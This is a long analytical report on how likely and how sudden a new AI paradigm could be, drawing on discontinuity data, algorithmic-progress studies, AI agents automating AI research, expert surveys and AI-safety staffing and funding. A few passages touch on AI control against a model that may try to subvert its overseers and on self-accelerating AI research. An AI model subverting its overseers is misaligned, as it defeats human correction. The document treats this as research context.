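It is more informative to start with many technologies and ask how often one of them suddenly leapt ahead. The research group AI Impacts attempted this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). Its researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public to find inventions that might have caused a jump. For each, they chose something measurable, such as the height of the tallest building, and collected historical data, which gave them 38 trends.

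They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention then raises it to 800, a gain that would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years early, and robust if, in their judgement, it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

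Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses possible causes for most of them.

| Event | What jumped | Years early | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | First of five record pyramids in about a century |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition, with too little demand |
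| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A technology already in use on land crossed the ocean |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed within weeks |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany gave up accuracy for range, to frighten Parisians |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft could at last fly far enough |
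| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a very valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and massive investment |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets could at last fly far enough |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | A new class of materials, discovered a year earlier |

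Few of these jumps resemble a conceptual breakthrough. Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor clearly followed a recent surprise in basic science, though the bridge's new theory may also count. Grace leaves open whether insights cause more jumps than steady work does.

The flight and the missile are more encouraging for anyone who hopes to get a warning. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before they could cross the Atlantic and set a transatlantic record. Grace thinks someone watching rockets improve could plausibly have predicted the missile's jump. Similarly, a new kind of AI might be improving much faster than language models while still being worse at everything. Someone who tracked only the best available system would miss it, which is a reason to also monitor designs that are not yet competitive.

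Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. That share is an upper limit, because the researchers were looking for technologies that had jumped. AI Impacts (2019) says in its notes on method that it chose cases without a formal procedure, and calls the set "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count of 50 technologies, 12 of which had big jumps. It guesses that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

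Large, robust jumps occurred on average about once per trend per thousand years. At that rate, AI would have about a 2% chance of such a jump over the next twenty years. This estimate is very crude, partly because some of the trends cover long periods when technology hardly changed.

AI moves so fast that a jump far too small for AI Impacts to count could still matter enormously. A jump equal to the five years of progress between the transformer and ChatGPT would fall short of its ten-year minimum for a moderate jump. The rarity of century-sized jumps is therefore weak evidence about how often five-year jumps occur.

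Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years or more. The best chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in error rates. But the contest had only two years of earlier results, too few to establish a clear trend. AlexNet also shows that an idea can transform a field without a large jump in measured performance.

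AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds the arguments that AGI will be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". It relies on an earlier and smaller count. Grace has since written that the larger study made jumps look more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

### How quickly AI's ideas spread

The history of AI's own ideas is more directly relevant. It also lets us ask how long people had after an idea became public before the leading systems depended on it. The dates below are approximate because most of these ideas had forerunners.

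| Idea | Influential early publication | Standard in leading systems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | About 2012 | About 26 years |
| Deep learning | 2006 | About 2012 | About 6 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | About 2019 | About 2 years |
| Training on human feedback | 2017 | 2022 | About 5 years |
| Reasoning models | 2022 | Early 2025 | About 3 years |

Backpropagation calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust them all. Versions of it existed before 1986, and it had some practical uses in the 1990s, but it came to dominate AI only when computers and datasets were big enough. Anyone worried about it would have had decades to prepare, but there was no field of AI safety in 1986, and researchers then had little reason to choose backpropagation over the hand-written rules that were the centre of attention.

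Deep learning left less time to respond, and in 2012 only a handful of people worked on the dangers of advanced AI. They could have changed direction within six years, but most of what they might have studied, such as how large language models mislead users, didn't exist yet.

The transformer was a better test, because by 2017 there were more safety researchers. Leading language models adopted the design within about two years. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed what much larger versions could do, and ChatGPT appeared more than two years later. Researchers who ignored the original paper and waited for GPT-3 still had time to change research topics before the technology reached the public, and many did. This supports the case for waiting until the form of the AI is known.

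Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped to develop training from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and training then favours the kind they prefer. They published the method in 2017, using video games and simulated robots, so they were already working on it before it helped turn language models into useful chatbots. Work meant for safety can therefore become part of the next advance, which is good if it makes the advance safer and bad if it mainly makes it happen sooner.

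Reasoning models arrived with the least warning. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that language models answer hard questions better if they write out their steps first. OpenAI released the first widely noticed model trained to reason at length, o1, in September 2024, and several competitors had their own within about six months. Outsiders could hardly have prepared in detail, since OpenAI had developed the training method in private. But the new systems were still language models, so most existing skills still applied, and safety researchers could examine the written reasoning, which was new to them.

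These five cases suggest that researchers can usually adapt to a new idea within the current paradigm, even when it spreads in months. They are weak evidence about a departure from the paradigm, where fewer skills would carry over. The gaps seem to be getting shorter, but with so few cases, moving one date by a few years could change the pattern.

The list also leaves out every idea that failed. In 2017, the year the transformer appeared, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published capsule networks, a design intended to help computers recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. Hinton was one of the field's most respected researchers, so capsules looked promising, but they never came into wide use. A safety researcher who had prepared for every promising idea of that year would have spent most of the time on ideas like capsules. In hindsight, there were five years to prepare between the transformer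 and ChatGPT, but in 2017 nobody could be sure that the transformer was the idea to prepare for.

### Whether new ideas come often enough

Scott Alexander's 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten uses the same history to argue that danger may be close even if language models can never become AGI. His estimate relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the next idea of that importance should take about nine more years. Applying the rule to modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, gives sixteen years.

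His point is about the earlier part of the range. In a common mathematical version of the rule, if *t* years have passed since the last such idea, the chance of waiting at least *s* more years for the next one is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

With *t* = 9 and *s* = 3 this is 75%, so the chance that the new idea arrives within three years is 25%. For an idea as big as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander gives the same figures, three years and five, and observes that people who expect AGI from language models think it will take about that long. So even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it doesn't follow that AGI is far away.

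He considers the objection that the easy ideas have already been found. He replies that, in practice, a growing field has more people looking for the harder ones, and that the number of AI researchers has grown extremely fast. He therefore expects the next idea to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who is sure that nothing will replace language models for thirty years, because the historical record doesn't support that confidence. But the same formula also gives a 25% chance that no idea as important as the transformer arrives for another 27 years, and a 25% chance that none as important as deep learning arrives for at least 48. If AGI needs two independent ideas as important as the transformer, each with these odds, the chance of getting both within nine years is 25%, compared with 50% for one.

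The choice of which ideas to count matters even more. Alexander lists neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, human feedback in 2022 and test-time compute in 2024. The last three arrived within seven years, but they all build on deep learning and stay within the current paradigm. Deep learning itself came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron. Ideas have come every few years only if refinements and extensions count, whereas people who want to prepare for a breakthrough mostly fear a departure from the current paradigm.

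The list also reflects hindsight, since it includes only the ideas that led to today's models. A similar list written in 1990 might have prominently included expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists.

Grace's data give some reason to doubt Alexander's expectation that a new paradigm would progress at about the same rate as language models. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress, and people would have less time to prepare than the old trend suggests.

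### Could a much better method have been missed?

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to be far more powerful than language models and to need far less computing power. An obvious reply, which he associates with the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that somebody would already have found such a method, because it would be worth a fortune and companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better AI.

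Byrnes gives examples of useful things that people could apparently have invented much earlier, though he grants that such oversights are rare. Travellers carried heavy suitcases for decades before anyone sold many with wheels. The "torpedo" baseball bat, which moves some of the wood closer to the handle, became famous only in 2025. He adds Bitcoin and, more tentatively, the nuclear chain reaction.

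The bat and the suitcase don't show much about AI, because few people were trying hard to improve either. When many skilled people look for something valuable, they usually find the easy improvements early. Nuclear energy is a closer comparison, because the world's best physicists were studying the nucleus. It shows that experts can miss a very important fact even when the evidence is in their own laboratory. Szilard couldn't have built a reactor in 1933, because nobody knew about fission. But in 1934 Fermi's experiments in Rome split uranium atoms without anyone realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that something like this might have happened, but other scientists paid little attention for more than four years.

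Byrnes also compares the missing method to the Riemann hypothesis, for which a long-standing million-dollar prize has brought no quick proof. He adds that many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find, so a method can be hard to discover without being complicated. Language models might help to find the next paradigm, in which case some of the people best placed to notice it would be at the large AI companies. But Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines or programming software.

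His main evidence is the human brain. It learns language, science and business without a data centre, and nobody knows how the cortex, its outer layer, does this. So there is at least one very efficient, undiscovered way of learning. This makes his case much stronger than one based on suitcases, but it doesn't show that the method is simple or that anyone will find it soon. Neuroscientists have already worked on the problem for decades.

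Christiano's side can also argue that people would find an incomplete version first. An early brainlike AI would probably do something useful, attract investment and improve publicly, as language models did. Byrnes answers that language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brainlike AI would have to learn nearly everything for itself. By the time it could do anything impressive, most of the hard work would be done. He guesses that superintelligence would then be at most about 30 person-years of research and two years away.

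History offers some support for both. The transatlantic cable was nearly useless until it reached the other side, and then it cut the time for a short message from over a week to less than a day. But telegraphs had worked on land for years, and the attempts to lay the cable were public. Byrnes's argument requires a technology that is useless and obscure until it is almost finished. That is possible, but only a few of the ten large jumps come close, and the closest, nuclear weapons, still took years of enormous effort after the decisive discovery.

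Both sides also rely on hand-picked examples. Byrnes chose inventions that came late. His critics can point to the many profitable technologies that improved steadily, but no list of past inventions includes the ones people are still missing. A better test would select a large set of inventions without knowing how late each one came, then estimate how long each had been feasible before somebody made it.

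## How likely a breakthrough looks now: measurements and expert surveys

Nobody has run that test, so anyone who needs a probability has to estimate it from other evidence. It helps to estimate separately the chance that a major new idea about how to build AI arrives within ten years and the chance that, if it does, it spreads too fast for safety researchers to change direction in time. With invented values of 30% and 20%, the chance of both would be 6%. The chance that the idea arrives but the field has time to respond, as it did after the transformer, would be 24%.

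As a rough check on the first value, Lindy's law puts the chance that something as important as deep learning arrives within ten years at about 38%, so a guess of 30% for a real departure is not unreasonably high. No equally simple rule exists for the second value, which depends mostly on how much computing power a new idea needs and who has it.

### Needing a breakthrough and expecting a sudden one

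Many people who say AGI needs a breakthrough seem to be warning of a surprise, but their claim includes neither of the two values.

Someone who thinks AGI needs no breakthrough can have more reason to fear a sudden one than someone who thinks it does. A sceptic who is certain that language models will never become AGI may also think that the missing idea is decades away and will take years to develop. If she puts the chance of finding it within ten years at 0.10, and the chance of then developing it quickly at 0.10, her chance of a sudden breakthrough in that period is 1%. An enthusiast who expects language models to reach AGI soon may think that they will then help to find something better, which companies will exploit at once. If he puts the same two chances at 0.50 and 0.40, his chance of a sudden breakthrough is 20%.

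The sceptic still has a reason to work on breakthroughs, since she thinks dangerous AI can't arrive without one. But she also expects plenty of warning, so she can reasonably work on something else for the next few years and return when a breakthrough appears.

### Where recent progress came from

Researchers usually measure the value of a new idea by how much computation it saves. If a new method reaches the old performance with a tenth of the computation, the gain is 10×. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, collects estimates of this gain for language model training, which range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The author's best guess is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

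At a gain of 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs differ far too little to explain this, so the rate doesn't imply that the field has a large new idea every few months. The post suggests two other sources of the gain. Developers have much better training data than they used to, and some old ideas save more computation the more of it a developer uses.

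Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the second effect. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. The individual gains, including the switch to the transformer, multiply to 21.7×, but the combined changes gave only 7.9×.

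They then trained transformers of many sizes alongside LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a fairly high error and about a twenty-ninth to reach a much lower one, so its advantage grew with scale. The researchers extended these curves to 2023 computing budgets, then used the re-estimated formulas of Hoffmann and colleagues to add an estimate for the change in how developers balance model size against training data.

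| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares are calculated on the logarithm of the total gain. Two changes account for 88% of that logarithm. Only one of them, the transformer, was a big new idea, and the other was the refinement given as an example earlier. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has consisted of long periods of small improvements interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and that future progress may also depend on finding new architectures.

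This fits the view that one idea can matter more than a decade of small improvements. But the same idea helped far less without a large computer. The researchers estimate that, with the computation available to a small experiment, all the progress since 2012 might come to about 20×, which is less than hardware improved over a similar period.

The 352× figure is an extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Leading models are thousands of times larger. Epoch AI's author finds the argument plausible but describes an earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. When the researchers varied the measured difference between the curves by 25%, the two big changes still accounted for most of the total. The researchers' results also fall short of an earlier estimate of 22,000×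 for the same period by a factor of 6.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers whether gains depend on scale in models that companies have released, but its data included too few leading models of different sizes to find out.

Better data may explain much of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. They studied only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Over the six years, newer data gave a gain of 12.0× and newer recipes gave 3.7×. This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings, because the transformer already existed by 2019 and the newer recipes added only refinements.

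Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work kept training stable as models grew, a benefit that a test on small models can't detect. Better data may also help large models less, because they have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. And most of the text collections they compared are different selections from the same crawl of the internet, so developers can't keep improving data indefinitely by selecting from it more carefully.

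*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 language models released from October 2022 to March 2025 instead of running experiments. It uses a regression to attribute differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, to training computation, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model. Among the best models, computation accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Shared progress was worth a 7.5-fold increase in computation over the period, while the computation used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold.

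These figures come from one test and stop in early 2025, when reasoning models had only just become widespread. Reinforcement learning has contributed a lot since then. The Epoch AI author notes that capabilities kept improving during a recent year when training compute hardly grew. Better data probably explains this more easily than scale does.

A more basic limit of all these studies is that they cover only neural networks trained on text, so they measure how ideas have behaved within deep learning. If a very different design existed and needed a thousandth of the computation, a regression on 809 language models would not reveal it. The studies are good evidence that ideas like the transformer bring their benefits only at scale, but much weaker evidence about a machine that learns as a brain does.

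### Whether a small group could leap ahead

Developing a new idea takes less computation than exploiting it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation used in the paper that introduced each one. About half could have been developed with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or on no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A quarter took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments in the transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight older chips.

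So a university group could have afforded the experiments behind the most important idea in the current paradigm. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, most of the later tests at larger scale, and closed companies' unpublished work. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which would exclude most universities but not a well-funded start-up.

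A small group may find it harder to recognise a good idea than to have one. If an idea's advantage grows with scale, a small test will understate it, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some useful ideas might even make small models worse. Small tests can also overstate an idea's value. Epoch AI's author cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A small group might therefore not know that it had found an idea as important as the transformer, and anyone monitoring the group might not know either.

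Small groups quickly catch up with what others could do before. Mertens and colleagues find that the computation needed for a fixed, rather low score on their test fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years. This could matter a great deal if last year's best model was already dangerous. But groups that catch up this way remain behind the leaders, and Byrnes's scenario needs a small team to pass them.

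Alexander points out that large companies already have the computing power to exploit a new idea. The evidence on scale therefore lowers the estimated chance of a leap by a small group, but has little effect on the estimated chance of a fast change inside a large company.

Suppose that of the invented 0.20, small groups account for 0.03 and large laboratories for 0.17. Then 0.9 percentage points of the 6% come from a leap by a small group, and 5.1 from a rapid change at a company that regulators already know about. On those numbers, rules that let governments see the laboratories' internal research would cover more of the danger than a search for obscure teams. Someone who finds Byrnes's argument from the human brain convincing would move much of the probability back to small groups, and the measurements couldn't be used to prove them wrong.

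### AI systems that do AI research

AI may help produce the next conceptual breakthrough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, the success rate of the company's AI agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

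OpenAI warns that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), an Argentine news report. The article also reports that researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, told OpenAI that every central idea came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

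For both models, researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. Some complained that the agents lack research taste. One had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. These are recollections from employees of a company that sells the agents, but they are more believable because they are not very favourable to the product.

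An outside test found weaker results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which recent models tried to invent a new machine-learning technique. The experimenters compared the models' attempts with a method that lets an AI learn from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper the models had never seen. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved at most 15% of the improvement that the paper's human authors had found. The experiment covered only one technique, and models might do better on another.

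The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes a much larger experiment that suggests the same conclusion. From August to November 2026, nearly a thousand AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Two AI judges then compared 202 of the studies with similar papers by people, without being told which were which.

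| Average score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims supported by the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Importance of the results | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The judges were AI systems, which may favour writing like their own, so the agents' large lead in rigour may be overstated. People narrowly won on novelty, even though such a bias would have worked against them. The organisers also noticed that the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests.

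*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) provides older evidence from a less demanding test. It describes a system that produced a complete paper, from idea to manuscript, which passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so this shows that an AI can produce acceptable research but is little evidence of whether it can produce important research.

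One plausible reason agents are better at refining than at inventing is that refinements are easier to check. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources. Measuring whether a program runs faster is quick, but finding out whether a new architecture is better may take a large and expensive training run. If agents speed up only the first kind of work, the second soon limits overall progress. For example, if training has two steps that each use half of the computation, eliminating the computation for one step only doubles overall efficiency.

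The same economists ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no extra people or chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They stress that the estimate is rough and that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. People outside economics share this worry. Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) with Chan, Winter and colleagues.

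An Epoch AI author now thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he did before studying where AI progress comes from. If much of that progress came from applying a few old ideas with more and more computation, a million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would achieve less than earlier models predict. He adds that this may not hold for progress from better data. Patel and Han report a similar point from Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, that automated researchers could test many data improvements simply by training models on different versions of the data.

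Automation probably raises the first of the two values for breakthroughs, because more ideas will be tried. It also affects where the ideas come from, since the best agents are language models that run on the companies' own chips, and the companies often use them before anyone else can. A design discovered by these agents could work very differently from today's systems and still come from the current paradigm, inside one of the few organisations that already build dangerous systems. Work on making today's agents honest and controllable would then also prepare for the breakthrough, because those agents would be designing the new system.

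The effect on the second value is harder to predict. Agents could help a company turn an idea into a finished system in weeks, but they could also help safety researchers understand it just as quickly. If automation raises the two invented values, the first from 0.30 to 0.45 and the second from 0.20 to 0.30, the chance of a sudden breakthrough rises from 6% to 13.5%. If the first value still rises to 0.45 but safety work speeds up more than development and the second falls to 0.10, the chance drops to 4.5%. How companies divide their agents' time between development and safety is therefore one of the few things that could lower the probability. OpenAI says the effort it recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, faster in absolute terms than any other major research area.

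### What experts say

People discussing whether AI needs a breakthrough often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the AAAI surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

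This is good evidence that many researchers expect AGI to need something more than scale, but the wording leaves open what that would be. A respondent who thought AGI required one more advance as significant as test-time compute could answer "unlikely" without expecting a departure from the current paradigm. The question also gave no date and didn't cover how quickly the missing idea would spread. Academics may also hope that ideas matter more than computing power, since they have little access to it.

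Other surveys ask when AI will reach a given level of capability, by any method. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Sarma and colleagues note that this date had been 2060 a year earlier. The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. When the survey asked about the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly the same, the median was 2116.

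The answers to two similar questions differed by 69 years, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single date. Sarma and colleagues report evidence, from a small set of past predictions, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. Surveys may also attract people unusually optimistic about the field.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. Alpöge has now proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, with a great deal of help from Claude. Whether AI "solved" it depends on how one divides the credit, but the quarter who said 30% or less now look too cautious.

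Panels and forecasting sites have mostly erred by expecting progress to be too slow. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition of AGI is less demanding than many. An influential model by Ajeya Cotra, which compares available computing power with estimates of how much computation a human brain does, gave a median of around 2050 when she published it in 2020. Similar calculations with newer data give about 2030.

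Forecasters who underestimated progress in general may also have underestimated the chance of a sudden breakthrough. But most of the progress that surprised them came from the current paradigm, so their record is at least as much reason to think that people are too quick to call a breakthrough necessary. For a 2021 study, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts and listed 40 possible limits of deep learning. The experts disagreed about, among other things, whether deep learning systems could learn to plan. That doubt is much harder to maintain now that agents can finish half a day's research on their own, though other items on the list may still stand.

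Well-known researchers remain divided. On 25 November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said he expected another age of research from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). The following month Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that scaling up current systems would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. LeCun thinks that scaling up language models won't produce AGI.

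All three men lead or have founded organisations that benefit when investors share their view of what comes next. Their statements also concern different things. Someone who agreed with Hassabis could expect his one or two breakthroughs to come from large laboratories and to resemble the transformer. Safety researchers would then face a familiar problem. Someone who agreed with LeCun would expect a design to which little of today's safety research may apply. Neither view implies that the new idea will arrive suddenly.

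Few surveys cover how suddenly a breakthrough would take effect, though it would be easy to do. A panel could estimate the chance that some method other than language models leads the field by 2036. It could then estimate how many months would pass, if that happened, between the first public sign that the method works and the first system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions of this kind because decision-makers can use the answers. A median of five years would suggest that most preparation can wait for the first sign, while a median of five months would suggest that most of it has to happen beforehand.

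## What preparation costs in people, money and attention

Preparation that must be done before the first sign of a breakthrough takes working years that people could spend on something else. How much is lost depends on how many suitable people there are and what they would otherwise do.

### How many people work on what

In September 2025, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 620 worked on technical research and 490 on policy, governance and advocacy. These estimates come from listing organisations and judging, mainly from their websites, how many staff worked on safety. The technical list includes Apart Research twice. It shows 10 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, though a member of the centre put the number at 18.

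The estimates also leave out people who study safety elsewhere, and there seem to be many of them. Two major machine-learning conferences accepted about 1,000 safety papers in 2026. An automated search of 954 of these papers found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150.

Very few people work on problems that don't assume the current paradigm. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates staffing for most lines of technical work. It gives no figure for agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals and agency are, so the table's figure for that field is the number of staff at the three organisations that specialised in it in 2025.

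| Line of work | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Safe motives for brainlike AI | 1–5 |
| Whether an AI that rewrites itself keeps its goals ("tiling agents") | 1–10 |
| Inferring an AI's goals whatever kind of hardware it runs on | 1–10 |
| Formal predictions of how powerful AI would behave | 1–10 |
| Agent foundations | About 8 |
| *For comparison:* reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 |
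| *For comparison:* adjusting models' behaviour through training and instructions | Over 500 |

The first five rows add up to between 12 and 43 people, perhaps fewer, since some researchers appear in more than one row. If the other 620 or so technical researchers all work on the current paradigm, there are between 13 and 51 of them for each person in the first five rows. Most of the 500 people in the last row work at AI companies and are not counted in the 620. Adding all 500 raises the range to between 25 and 92.

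A count of papers gives a similar result. Of the 2,328 safety papers that three leading conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, a language model classified 27 as agent foundations, or one in 86. But conference papers are a poor measure of new kinds of safety work. The same count includes only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of an AI that may be trying to subvert its overseers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year.

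The staffing figures are no more trustworthy than the paper counts. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and say they mostly miss early-stage work, which probably includes some preparation for breakthroughs. A commenter from AE Studio, which the review covers, complained that the original version listed three of the company's publications under titles that a language model seemed to have invented.

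The ratio is therefore between about 13 and 90 to one. In the earlier invented example, the next researcher should prepare for a breakthrough only if the ratio was above 95 to one. Today's ratio is lower, but the formula also requires a guess about all future work, which headcounts don't measure. The trend is clearer, since agent foundations lost its largest team, about ten people at MIRI, in 2024 while the rest of the field grew.

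### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 it committed about as much as in all of 2025.

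Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, covers thirteen funders. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. They count some money twice because funders give to one another, and they exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. Some of the 2026 money may also not arrive this year, since the total includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of its AI grants.

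These figures don't show how much goes to work on breakthroughs, but it can't be much. If the 12 to 43 researchers each cost $300,000 a year, the total is between $4 million and $13 million, less than 1% of the expected $1.85 billion. Funders could double this work without noticeably reducing their other spending. Finding another 12 to 43 people who could do it well would be much harder.

### Why people are scarcer than money

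Coefficient Giving's commitments are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would rise by less than half over those two years. Some of the extra money pays for computing power or higher salaries, which help existing researchers do more but don't immediately add new ones.

Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In 2026 it extended the deadline for its own recruitment drive because too few people had applied, according to its post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Kairos, which trains newcomers to the field, argued in April 2026 that generalists, such as people who can start and run organisations, had replaced researchers as the biggest shortage. Both organisations were recruiting when they made these claims, which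 gave them a reason to emphasise the shortage.

Many people want to do this work. In July 2026 a new fund, grantmaking.ai, distributed $1 million among 33 of its 581 applicants. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for research on AI that accepts correction, much of which doesn't depend on a particular design. Its first round split $132,000 among eight of more than 100 applicants. Some of the rejected proposals may have been good. But if funders with plenty of money turn down most applicants, they probably lack people they trust to work with little supervision.

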